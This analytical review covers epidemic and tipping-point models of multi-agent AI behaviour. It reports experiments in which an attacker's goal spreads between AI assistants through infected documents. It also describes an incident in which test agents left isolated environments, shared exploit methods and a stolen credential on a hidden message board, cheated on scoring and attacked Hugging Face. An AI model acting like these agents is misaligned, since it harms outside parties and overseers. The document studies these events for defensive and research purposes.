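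The researchers ran four models in 36 small groups of 3 to 12 assistants, then in three larger groups of 30. A hop in the table is one step in a chain of infections.

| Model | Average share infected, small groups | Chance that a chain continues after each hop | Share infected, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 71% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 84% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 93% | 90–100% |
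| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% | 90–100% |

The chances of continuing include a correction for chains that stopped only because the simulation ended. Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial. The correction treated a chain as unfinished if all the assistants were infected, or if the run ended within three time steps of the chain's deepest hop. The cutoff was three steps because about 90% of hops took no longer than that. Of 69 runs with DeepSeek, 65 counted as unfinished. Without the correction, the most contagious cases would have looked much less contagious.

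Some infected assistants also lost the ability to infect others. In the small groups, 98% of DeepSeek assistants took on the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept the instructions for passing it on. A count of infected agents can therefore overstate how many are contagious.

#### Early and late reproduction numbers

In the large groups, each assistant infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. These reproduction numbers were measured, unlike those calculated from Wu and colleagues' experiment. They later fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, which was bound to happen in a closed group. Each large group started with three infected documents, so if three assistants caught the goal from those and all 30 ended up infected, the 30 assistants would have caused the other 27 infections, an average of 0.9 each. An R calculated from a whole outbreak in a small group would therefore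 understate how contagious the behaviour was at the start.

With R between 1.3 and 2.1 and a tenth of the population infected at the start, the basic equations predict that 57–85% of assistants will eventually be infected. The actual range was 60–100%. One likely reason for the higher figures is that documents stay infectious even if the assistant that wrote them recovers. In one DeepSeek run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Including the assistants that those 14 went on to infect, the document accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Some chains paused for more than 20 time steps and then resumed when an old file was opened. Clearing the assistants' memories would not end such an outbreak, and a quiet period would not show that it was over.

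The basic equations also predict exponential growth at the start, but here the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. Assistants that read an infected document usually adopted the goal (69% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna and always for DeepSeek). But only 18–55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected, depending on the model. The speed of the spread therefore depended largely on which documents each assistant happened to read, and a forecast that assumed regular doubling would have predicted much faster growth than occurred.

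These numbers come from a deliberate attack, which the researchers adapted to each model, in a system that let assistants contact outside servers. They gave up on a fifth model, Grok 4.6, because of the cost. At that point, the attack was getting past the first assistant in only about 20% of runs. The measured R therefore comes only from models on which the attack worked, and is weak evidence about unsafe plans that arise by accident.

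### When the average misleads

In the large groups, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

To see what this does to a forecast, suppose that 53% of infected agents infect nobody, 27% infect two others and 20% infect seven. The average is 1.94, close to the R of 2 in the earlier example. If x is the chance that an outbreak from a single agent dies out, then:

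x = 0.53 + 0.27x² + 0.20x⁷

The equation contains powers of x because an agent that infects two others starts two chains, and both must die out for the outbreak to end. The solution is x = 0.66, compared with about 0.2 for a Poisson distribution with nearly the same average.

A forecaster who knew only the average would therefore be too confident that any given incident would grow. A company that had seen two incidents die out might make the opposite mistake and conclude that R was below 1, but with this distribution, two incidents in a row would die out 43% of the time. The third might reach an agent whose documents everyone reads, and then spread much faster than the average suggests.

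Uneven spread also makes outbreaks easier to control if defenders can identify the main spreaders. In this example, stopping the 20% from infecting anyone would lower R to 0.54, while making a random 20% of agents immune would lower it only to 1.55. The researchers suggest checking the most widely shared documents first. A company could often identify them in advance from its records of who opens each document.

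The measured 53% probably exaggerates how uneven the early spread was, because it includes assistants infected late, when few others were left to infect. The sample was also small, with 12 runs of 30 assistants each.

### Contagion or a common cause at Hugging Face?

The largest known case of AI agents joining in harmful behaviour occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated environments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them took part in an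 attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The 58% obtained by dividing 700 by 1,200 is not a probability of infection, because many of the 1,200 agents had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. However, 700 is no more than a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents in the test. An epidemic model requires the number of agents that could have become infected, which here depends on whether an agent had to see the board first.

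#### Evidence of contact

Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the method and posted it on the board. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%, as hundreds of them dropped other projects. OpenAI's technical report also describes how agents in separate tests reproduced the method and shared a stolen credential on the board.

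The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that other agents' behaviour influenced at least some of them. One noted that the attack went beyond its task but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is close to what Wu and colleagues mean by adoption, since the agent recognised the plan as improper and followed it anyway.

#### Evidence of a common cause

The agents also shared a goal before they met. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs in the test were impossible to break into in the required way, so many agents looked for ways to cheat. METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them, or access to it. An agent can want to know how it will be scored without anyone suggesting it. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help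 others. The categories overlap, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model that face the same obstacle can easily have the same idea, and METR found several examples. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes before a third clearly copied the idea. According to OpenAI, two agents also independently gained the same control over the machines running their environments.

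A third possible explanation, besides contagion in July and independent discovery, is that copies of the research model behind the July attack looked for other agents because similar behaviour had helped them in training. OpenAI reports that agents had begun using an improvised message board during training in May, and that this model was trained while such a board was available. The agents' choice of Hugging Face as a target is also less surprising given another episode in May, when an agent that needed a missing file searched the company's website and used a login token that somebody had left exposed.

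The evidence fits a mixture of these routes. The tasks and the training probably explain why the agents tried to cheat, while the board spread the method of attack and drew agents away from other work. Wu and colleagues reach no conclusion about how the agents first found each other, but list a hidden channel, common inputs and independent discovery as possible explanations.

### Why an epidemic model needs the distinction

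The basic equations allow new infections only through contact. To include agents that start the behaviour by themselves, modellers can add a rate a at which this happens:

dI/dt = (a + βI)S − γI

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 agents are taking part in an attack and 27 more join in the next hour. Ignoring recovery, contact alone could explain this if β is 0.3, since 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 27. Independent discovery alone could also explain it if a is 0.03, since 0.03 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 27. Once 500 agents are taking part, there would be 75 new ones per hour under the first explanation and 15 under the second. Shutting down the message board would stop all new cases under the first explanation and none under the second.

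If both routes operate, keeping R below 1 prevents a large outbreak from a single case, but new cases still arise at the rate a, and each leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting the original. Lowering the rate a requires a change that affects every agent, even those that never communicate. Examples include removing impossible tasks and training the model differently. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when models run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

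The growth curve of the July attack cannot show how much each route contributed. Some of the increase in activity came from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Activity then fell largely because many agents stopped running at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Anyone who fitted the basic equations to this rise and fall would wrongly count the new launches as contagion and the mass shutdown as recovery.

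METR's data also cover only agents that used the main board, so they cannot show how often agents without access to it would have tried the same thing. A controlled test could simulate all outside systems and give the same impossible tasks to two groups of agents, only one of which could communicate. The attack rate among the isolated agents would provide an estimate of a. For the connected agents, Wu and colleagues propose recording which messages each session read and what it did afterwards, which would allow researchers to estimate β from actual transmissions.

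## Sudden shifts in populations of machines and people

In an epidemic model, harm starts with one agent and passes to others, but a population can also cause harm when every member works as intended. A navigation app can save one driver time by suggesting an empty side street, but a thousand drivers who take it at once will block it. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of research on trading algorithms, chatbots and self-driving cars, describes populations of people and machines as systems whose collective outcomes nobody can deduce from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone.

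Models of these populations borrow from ecology and from physics, which has equations for abrupt changes such as the freezing of water.

### Trading algorithms that crowd together

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 on the US stock market took about five minutes. Neil Johnson, a physicist who has also forecast when AI-enabled attacks will become frequent, searched with several colleagues for crashes too fast for people to react to. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, examined the prices of many stocks from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond. They counted a movement as an ultrafast event if it met three conditions:

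- The price moved in the same direction at least ten times before it turned.
- It changed by more than 0.8% in total.
- The whole movement took less than 1.5 seconds.

They found 18,520 such events, more than ten per trading day. A better-known 2013 article, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, extended this work.

The sizes of events that lasted more than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern no longer held when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds, or upward spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that people influence the slower events, while machines alone drive the faster ones.

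Their explanation is a model of crowding. Each of N traders watches the last m price movements, recorded only as up or down, and uses whichever of its few buying and selling strategies has worked best lately. The model contains 2^(m+1) different strategies. If traders can consider a long history, there are more strategies than traders, so few traders share one. An algorithm that has to act within milliseconds can consider only a short history, so many algorithms end up with the same strategy and buy or sell together.

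The typical size of a price swing, measured as the surplus of buyers over sellers or the reverse, is approximately:

few strategies: between N/√(3 × 2^(m+1)) and N/√(3 × 2^m)

many strategies: √(N × (1 − N/2^(m+1)))

With 1,000 traders and a history of 12 movements, the typical surplus is about 30 traders. With a history of three movements, there are only 16 strategies and the surplus is between 144 and 204, so swings are five to seven times as large even though no trader has malfunctioned. In the model, adding traders with random strategies would shrink the swings by at most about 30%, but adding traders who do the opposite of the most popular strategies would shrink them about tenfold.

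#### Did crowding cause the events?

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested this explanation on 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. If many algorithms were reacting to one another, the price should move in many small steps. In about 60% of the events, however, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5%, and in 40–45% a single order was enough to meet the 0.8% condition. A person could have placed such an order, so the speed of a price movement does not prove that machines drove it.

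Their data recorded times only to the nearest second and did not identify who placed each order. They therefore showed that many events could have happened without a crowd of algorithms, but not that people caused them.

Braun and colleagues think the number of waiting orders matters more. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008 and Apple shares had nine. Apple had waiting orders at almost every price, while Goldman Sachs had many gaps, so an order of the same size moved its price further. Such gaps could also explain why the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson and colleagues had compared those events to small cracks that appear before a structure breaks, but the financial crisis could have driven away buyers and sellers of bank shares, and the gaps they left would have produced more events.

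Newer data with finer timing support this. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded stocks from 2014 and 100 from 2021, and found 526 events in the first year and 1,461 in the second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began, a sign that waiting orders had become scarce. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on 28 January, mostly in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against the stock rushed to buy it back. Excluding that day, 2021 still had 1.8 times as many events as 2014.

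One study supports the idea that small crashes can lead to large ones. On 15 October 2014, a flash crash in US government bonds began at 9:33, three minutes after the stock market opened. Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, counted 13 ultrafast events in those three minutes, compared with an average of 2.5 and a maximum of five in the same three minutes on the previous ten weekdays. Levine and colleagues suggest that algorithms detected the instability and moved money from shares into bonds. But nervous traders could have caused both the ultrafast events and the bond crash, and they acknowledge that they cannot show direct cause and effect.

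Ultrafast events are well established and still common, but crowding is only one possible cause, and probably not the main one. Researchers could test for crowding directly if exchanges gave them records that identify the trader behind each order. If crowding were the cause, those records would show many separate algorithms selling within the same few milliseconds.

### AI agents that share a scarce resource

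In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), Johnson applies similar ideas to AI agents. For example, seven electric cars might share a few charging points, with each car's software deciding in every round whether to request one. If requests do not exceed the capacity C, the cars that made a request gain a point and the others lose one. If requests exceed C, the charging points are overloaded and the scores are reversed.

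Johnson used six small language models, one of them twice, to play the seven agents. The largest had 410 million parameters, and some belonged to the GPT-2 family from 2019. They did not reason about the game. Each received a list of how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program converted the prediction into f, the probability that demand would fit the capacity. The agent then made a request with probability:

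p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Here p is the agent's disposition. At p = 1 it follows the forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents | Does p adapt to results? | Do agents form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | independent coin tosses, with chance C/7 of a request | no | no |
| 2 | identical models | yes | no |
| 3 | different models | no | no |
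| 4 | different models | yes | no |
| 5 | different models | yes | yes, with agents of similar disposition |

Johnson simulated levels 3 to 5 in 20 runs of 500 rounds for each capacity from 1 to 6, and calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically. When the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, level 1 caused the fewest overloads. Above that, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded the resource. He concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps, and that developers can know this ratio before they release a device.

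He attributes the turning point to group size. Level 5 agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a single outsider. Three agents acting together exceed a capacity of 2 but fit within a capacity of 4, even if the outsider joins them. Splitting into groups also keeps all seven agents from acting as one herd. In a test with 15 agents, letting them form groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 but raised it by 8.9 points at a capacity of 10.

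#### Is sophistication the cause?

The comparison favours level 1 agents when the resource is scarce, because their coin tosses are already matched to the capacity. The sophisticated agents never learn the capacity, although the program uses it to convert their forecasts. At high capacity, level 5 agents still made only three or four requests per round on average, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

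A much simpler population behaves similarly. The table gives the overload rates for seven agents that toss coins, which are either weighted to match the capacity, as at level 1, or fair regardless of the capacity.

| Capacity | Chance matched to capacity | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin is worse up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 up, so the two columns cross near half the population, as Johnson's curves do. At a capacity of 1, level 5 agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, close to the fair coin's 94%. The turning point may therefore arise because the agents make requests about half the time, not because of how sophisticated they are.

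This affects Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give all the cars the same cheap software. That would work if the software in each car requested charging with probability 2/7. Equally cheap software that requested it with probability 1/2 would overload the charging points 77% of the time.

His finding that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails also needs careful interpretation. At a capacity of 1, agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. But the resource was available in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine tenths of those wins came from correctly staying away. A car that stayed away would count as winning even though its battery was still empty.

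Johnson also wrote the rules by which agents joined and left groups, so the groups did not form spontaneously. He lists as an open question whether real devices would form groups by themselves.

### When agents reason alike

The small models in Johnson's main experiment are all about equally weak, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens as models become more capable. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had commercial models play a similar game and told them the number of players and the capacity. With four agents and a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by an independent coin toss, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

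Mori and Johnson warn that their runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and how they added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. Personality had a bigger effect. With three larger models and a capacity of 1, agents described as cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, compared with 89% for those described as optimistic. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested.

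A formula in the study shows why similar reasoning can be dangerous. If each of N agents makes a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then the variance of total demand is:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Suppose that 100 agents share a resource that can handle 60 requests per round, and each agent makes a request in half of the rounds on average. If they choose independently, they overload the resource in about 2% of rounds. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is only 0.1, total demand still averages 50, but its variance is 10.9 times as large and the agents overload the resource in about a quarter of rounds. Agents based on the same model and reading the same information could easily be that correlated.

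#### A test with newer models

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested five newer models on a more realistic task. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, nine agents remained for the final round, when server A could process six jobs and server B could process two.

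When the agents learned that a job had succeeded on server A, most or all of them chose it. This helped overall, and for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the share of missed deadlines fell from 29.7% to 18.8%. But in all 24 groups of Haiku agents that knew server A could recover and saw the record of success, all nine agents chose server A. This left server B idle, and they completed six jobs instead of a possible eight. If each agent had chosen server B with a probability of two in nine, without communicating, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

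Each agent was right that server A was working. But an agent that expected the other eight to choose server A would have done better to choose server B, where it was certain to succeed, than server A, where its chance was two in three. Because the agents were identical and had the same information, they had no obvious way to decide which of them should go to B.

In an earlier round, with 12 agents left, the agents had to work out for themselves that server A might have recovered. With a detailed status report, 99% of the Haiku agents tried server A, and they completed an average of 6.1 of eight possible jobs. Only 58% of the agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna tried it, but they completed an average of 7.5.

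Changing the layout of the report could also shift nearly the whole group. When a shorter report gave the same capacities but no separate time for each server, only 1.4% of the Haiku agents tried server A. A company could unintentionally cause such a shift by redesigning a status page.

Ezaki and colleagues remedied this by giving each agent a number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups spread out more across the servers and completed more jobs when their members had different numbers than when they all had the same one. The agents' overall preference for each server barely changed. Better judgement can therefore make a group do worse when there is too little capacity for everyone to act on the same correct conclusion and nothing makes its members act differently.

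### How a small rise in the share of AI could tip a majority

In all these experiments, the machines competed only with one another. *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey, 2022) models a population in which people and AI agents influence each other's opinions. Each member answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient should have an operation.

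They adapted the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain how a material becomes magnetic. In the original, each atom points up or down and tends to align with others. Contucci and colleagues added interactions among three members, such as two doctors and an AI system, or one doctor and two AI systems. In a population with only one kind of member, the average opinion m runs from −1 if everyone says no to +1 if everyone says yes, and satisfies:

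m = tanh(Km² + Jm + h)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. J is the strength of influence between pairs, K is the strength of three-way influence and h is a general bias towards one answer. (In the fish pond, K stood for the number of fish the pond could support.)

The squared term makes the change abrupt. When m is 0.1, three-way influence is 0.01K, so a small majority affects almost nobody. When m is 0.9, it is 0.81K, so a large majority can sustain itself. If J and h are zero, the population is evenly split until K reaches about 2.016. The average opinion then jumps to 0.95, meaning 97% say yes.

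For a mixed population, the model has a separate strength for each combination of people and AI agents. Suppose that only mixed groups of three matter and that their strength is 4. Solving the equations then gives an even split as long as AI agents make up no more than 20% of the population. At 21%, about 95% of the population says yes, including 93% of the people. If the strength is 3, the jump comes at about 33%, and if it is 2.6, there is no jump at any share of AI agents.

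#### Nobody has measured the strengths

The result depends on those strengths. Contucci and colleagues chose the values to illustrate what could happen, without measuring any of them. They suggest estimating the strengths from data, as researchers have done with related models of health screening and immigration. Until someone does, the model cannot predict whether a particular hospital or company is near a threshold.

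The equations also contain nothing specific to AI. In the example, the population returns to an even split once AI agents make up more than about 80% of it, because there are then too few people for the mixed groups. The same would happen with two professions or two political parties. Contucci and colleagues accept that their approach applies to other mixtures. To make it a model of AI, they would need evidence that AI agents influence people differently from how people influence each other.

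When K is positive, the three-way term also makes any two members who agree push the third towards yes, even if both said no. This is a poor description of colleagues discussing a patient, though it may suit some physical systems.

Contucci and colleagues also assume that everyone influences everyone else and that opinions have had time to settle, though they point out that doctors making an urgent decision may not have that time. The assumption about time matters because the equations give the most stable state, while a real population can stay in a less stable one. An evenly split population has almost no three-way influence to move it, so it could remain split well after the share of AI passed 20%. Once a majority for yes had formed, it would last until the share fell to about 16%. A hospital that noticed the shift at 21% and went back to 19% would therefore not undo it.

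### Who can still decide?

A tipping point is more serious if people can't reverse it. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model this problem in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published in April by the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, to examine how much power people still have over collective decisions.

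In that theory, a decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a choice by agreeing on it, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens if AI systems take over the seats one by one.

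| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Minimal coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten ways in which people can decide by themselves, although they still hold four of the five seats. The third replacement removes the last remaining way.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three indicators: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe how people can lose power when they leave decision-making roles, when AI systems gain such roles, or when AI systems control which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system reduces a hundred job applicants to a shortlist of three, the managers who vote on the shortlist have no say over the other 97, and an inspector who counted only the managers'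 votes would miss this.

Their main mathematical result is that the loss of agency has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They suggest monitoring how far an institution is from this state. But an institution could also be in this state without AI. A human dictator would fit the description, and so would a committee that requires unanimity, because its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. The number of minimal decisive coalitions is therefore informative only together with their size and membership.

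The end state also doesn't prove that the loss is irreversible. That depends on whether people still have the skills and institutions to resume making decisions themselves. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test this. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI system for a day and record how well the staff manage.

They also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. A minimum number of seats would protect people's formal power but not necessarily their independence. In the example with a 21% share of AI, people still hold 79% of the votes and could outvote the AI agents. A count of coalitions based on votes would hardly change as the AI share rose from 20% to 21%, yet people's own opinion went from an even split to 93% in favour.

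## Forecasting the date of frequent AI-enabled attacks

Epidemic models and tipping points can show which conditions are dangerous, but not when those conditions will arise. *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2024), however, predicted that "bad actors" on social media would carry out AI attacks almost daily by mid-2024, in time for the US presidential election campaign.

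Johnson and his colleagues considered AI-enabled attacks too new for reliable data, so they extrapolated from two older series. GW Today's *Malicious AI Activity Likely to Escalate into Daily Occurrence in 2024* (2024), their university's announcement, describes these as algorithm attacks on US financial markets in 2008 and Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013. The researchers then estimated when AI-enabled attacks would become frequent, using a formula that Johnson had earlier applied to insurgencies.

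### The Red Queen's lead

Biologists named the Red Queen hypothesis, which describes evolutionary arms races, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". When a host evolves a better defence, for example, selection favours parasites that can evade it, so both sides keep changing and neither gains a lasting advantage.

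*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran et al., 2011) applies the idea to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Red Queen is the insurgency, and her opponent, the Blue King, is the stronger coalition military. They would stay level if he matched each of her advances immediately, but he takes time to respond, so she sometimes gets ahead.

They model her lead as a series of coin tosses, in which heads adds one and tails subtracts one. After n tosses, the typical distance from the start is about √n, or n to the power of 0.5. If the steps are related to one another, the power can be a different number, b. Johnson and colleagues assume that insurgents attack more often in proportion to their lead, which gives the escalation curve:

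τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the first gap between attacks and τₙ is the nth. If the military counters every insurgent advance, b is close to 0 and the gaps stay the same. If it never responds, the insurgents' lead grows by the same amount with each attack and b is 1. A value above 1 means the insurgents are accelerating, and a negative value means attacks are becoming rarer.

#### How well the curve worked

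Johnson and colleagues counted the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. Provinces with a longer first gap tended to escalate faster, roughly according to:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25

The first gap alone is therefore enough to forecast all the later ones. Johnson and colleagues compared such forecasts with events over several years in three Afghan provinces and found good agreement. Even the worst forecast had the right order of magnitude. Part of the relationship between b and τ₁ may come from the fitting itself, because a line that starts higher has to fall more steeply to pass through the same later points. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported in *Science* that the first gaps also indicated the later pace of attacks by terrorist groups worldwide.

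About half of the provinces had too few fatal days to fit a curve. After only two attacks, a forecaster can't know whether a province will have enough. The Monkey Cage (2011), a political science blog, pointed out that the method works if the insurgents' adaptation follows a stable pattern. The pattern was not stable in Iraq, because the gaps between attacks began to lengthen around the time the US sent more troops.

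### Other explanations, and attacks that don't escalate

*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012) found the same kind of curve in attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008, but attributed it to the groups' growth. An attack brings publicity, which brings recruits, who form new cells. Each cell takes as long as before to plan an attack, but more cells are planning at once. If every attack adds the same number of cells, b is 1, which is also the measured average. b ranged from 0.1 for reactionary groups, of which there were only five, to 1.7 for religious groups.

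If the number of members limits the pace of attacks, AI could break the pattern, since one person with the right software might do the work of many. Clauset and Gleditsch thought that cyberterrorism would still need people, but perhaps far fewer. If the Red Queen explanation is right, the pace depends more on how quickly defenders such as social media companies respond.

Some attacks do not follow the curve. *Common statistical patterns in urban terrorism* examines 40 cities and finds that the gaps between attacks fit an exponential distribution, as they would if attacks came at random at a constant average rate. Drone strikes also depart from the curve, according to *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014), which attributes their timing to the resources and internal constraints of the stronger side. For a new kind of attack, forecasters would therefore have to guess both whether attacks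 will escalate and the value of b.

### How the forecast arrived at mid-2024

Johnson and colleagues took both τ₁ and b for AI from the cyberattack series. They chose a first gap of 100 days and noted that this was also roughly the time between the launch of ChatGPT and the next wave of similar systems in 2023, although that is a gap between product releases rather than attacks.

Their article gives the other value as "log β ≈ 2", where β is their symbol for b. Read literally, this means b is 100, which would make the second gap far shorter than a billionth of a second. They presumably meant that b was about 2. The table shows how much the value of b matters when the first gap is 100 days.

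| b | Attack at which the gap reaches one day | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (coin tosses) | 10,000th | 54 years |
| 0.57 (from the formula for Afghan provinces) | about 3,200th | 20 years |
| 1 (no response from defenders) | 100th | 519 days |
| 2 (probably the value in the forecast) | 10th | 155 days |

With b = 1, the gaps are 100 days, 50 days, 33 days and so on. The gap shrinks to one day at the hundredth, and the first hundred gaps add up to 519 days. With b = 2, the gaps are 100, 25, 11 and 6 days and so on, and the tenth is one day.

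A b value of 2 is hard to reconcile with the Red Queen idea. At that value, the attackers' lead is 100 times as large after ten attacks as after one, so they are accelerating as if nobody were opposing them. Only a few provinces in the earlier study had a b above 1. Cyberattacks might escalate faster than insurgencies because, as *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (Johnson, 2011) argued, attackers can assemble and send a computer worm much more quickly than a bomb. But social media companies can also change their software quickly.

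Johnson and colleagues cite the market series as support for their values, but the attackers in it are traders' ultrafast algorithms. If the events resemble those in Johnson's trading-machine study, a single large order may have caused many of them.

#### The first gap and the starting date

An error in the first gap can also shift the forecast by years. With b = 1, attacks become daily after 29 days if the first gap is 10 days, but after about 20 years if it is 1,000 days. Errors of this size are realistic, because in the distribution that Clauset and Gleditsch fitted to terrorist groups, about a third of first gaps differ from the typical one by more than a factor of ten.

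The forecast also needs a starting date, which the article doesn't give. Counting 155 days from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gives early May 2023, before the forecast existed. An earlier version, *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (Johnson, Sear and Illari, 2023), used the same values but predicted daily attacks by early 2024. It came out in August 2023, and 155 days from the start of that month is early January 2024. The final article came out on 23 January 2024, and 155 days from then is late June. Johnson and colleagues may therefore have counted from around the time each version was released. If so, the predicted date moved by half a year because the article appeared later, not because of new evidence about attacks.

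They called their estimates "obviously crude" and their predictions "strictly speaking speculative", but didn't give a range of dates or a probability. They suggested improving the estimates as real attacks occurred. In principle, two gaps between attacks are enough to calculate b. If the first gap is 100 days, then b is 0.5 if the second is 71 days, 1 if it is 50 days and 2 if it is 25 days. But gaps vary so much that a useful estimate would need many more of them.

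### The parts that do not need a date

The date is the only part of the article that relies on the escalation curve. The rest maps hateful online communities and the mainstream communities they link to, which together have more than a billion members. It also models how an agency, such as a platform's moderators, could control the hateful communities. In the model, hateful communities link up into clusters, and the agency breaks a cluster's links when it finds one weaker than its own.

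If x is the agency's strength divided by that of the bad actors, and x is at least 1, the number of clusters of strength s is proportional to s^(−α), where:

α = 2 + x²/(2x + 1)

α is 2.33 when the two sides are equally strong and reaches 3 when the agency is about 2.4 times as strong. Very large clusters can keep appearing while α is below 3, because the standard deviation of cluster strength is theoretically infinite, but they become rare once α is above 3. This forecast is conditional on the two sides' relative strength, so it could be right even if the date was wrong. To use it, a platform would first have to measure its own strength on the same scale as the bad actors' strength, which Johnson and colleagues usually take to be the number of bad-actor communities.

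### What would count as an attack?

Johnson and colleagues classify a community as a bad-actor community if at least two of its 20 most recent posts contain hate speech (as the US Department of Justice defines it), extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism. They do not define an attack, and they variously forecast daily "attacks", "activity" and "successful events". Scientific American took the forecast to mean that AI would help spread toxic content almost every day, which is a much weaker claim than that an attack would succeed every day.

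In the earlier work on insurgents, Johnson and colleagues left out attacks that killed no soldiers because those already happened almost every day, so there was no escalation left to measure. The same could be true of toxic posts written with AI. According to the 2024 article, bad actors need only GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that they can run continuously on a laptop. They can therefore post every day from the start, without the gradual escalation that the curve describes.

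In July 2024, US authorities exposed a Russian network of nearly 1,000 fake social media accounts, according to *AI-driven disinformation*. Russian intelligence services had used an AI tool called Meliorator to create and manage the accounts, giving them realistic profile pictures, political views and life stories. Even if each account posted only once a month, the network would have produced more than 30 posts a day.

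This network alone would make the forecast true if each post counted as an attack, though the forecast might have been just as true a year earlier. If each operation counts as one attack instead, the network adds only one, and daily attacks would mean about 180 new operations in half a year. It is also unclear whether the network should count at all, because an intelligence service ran it and the article's definition concerns online communities that post hateful content.

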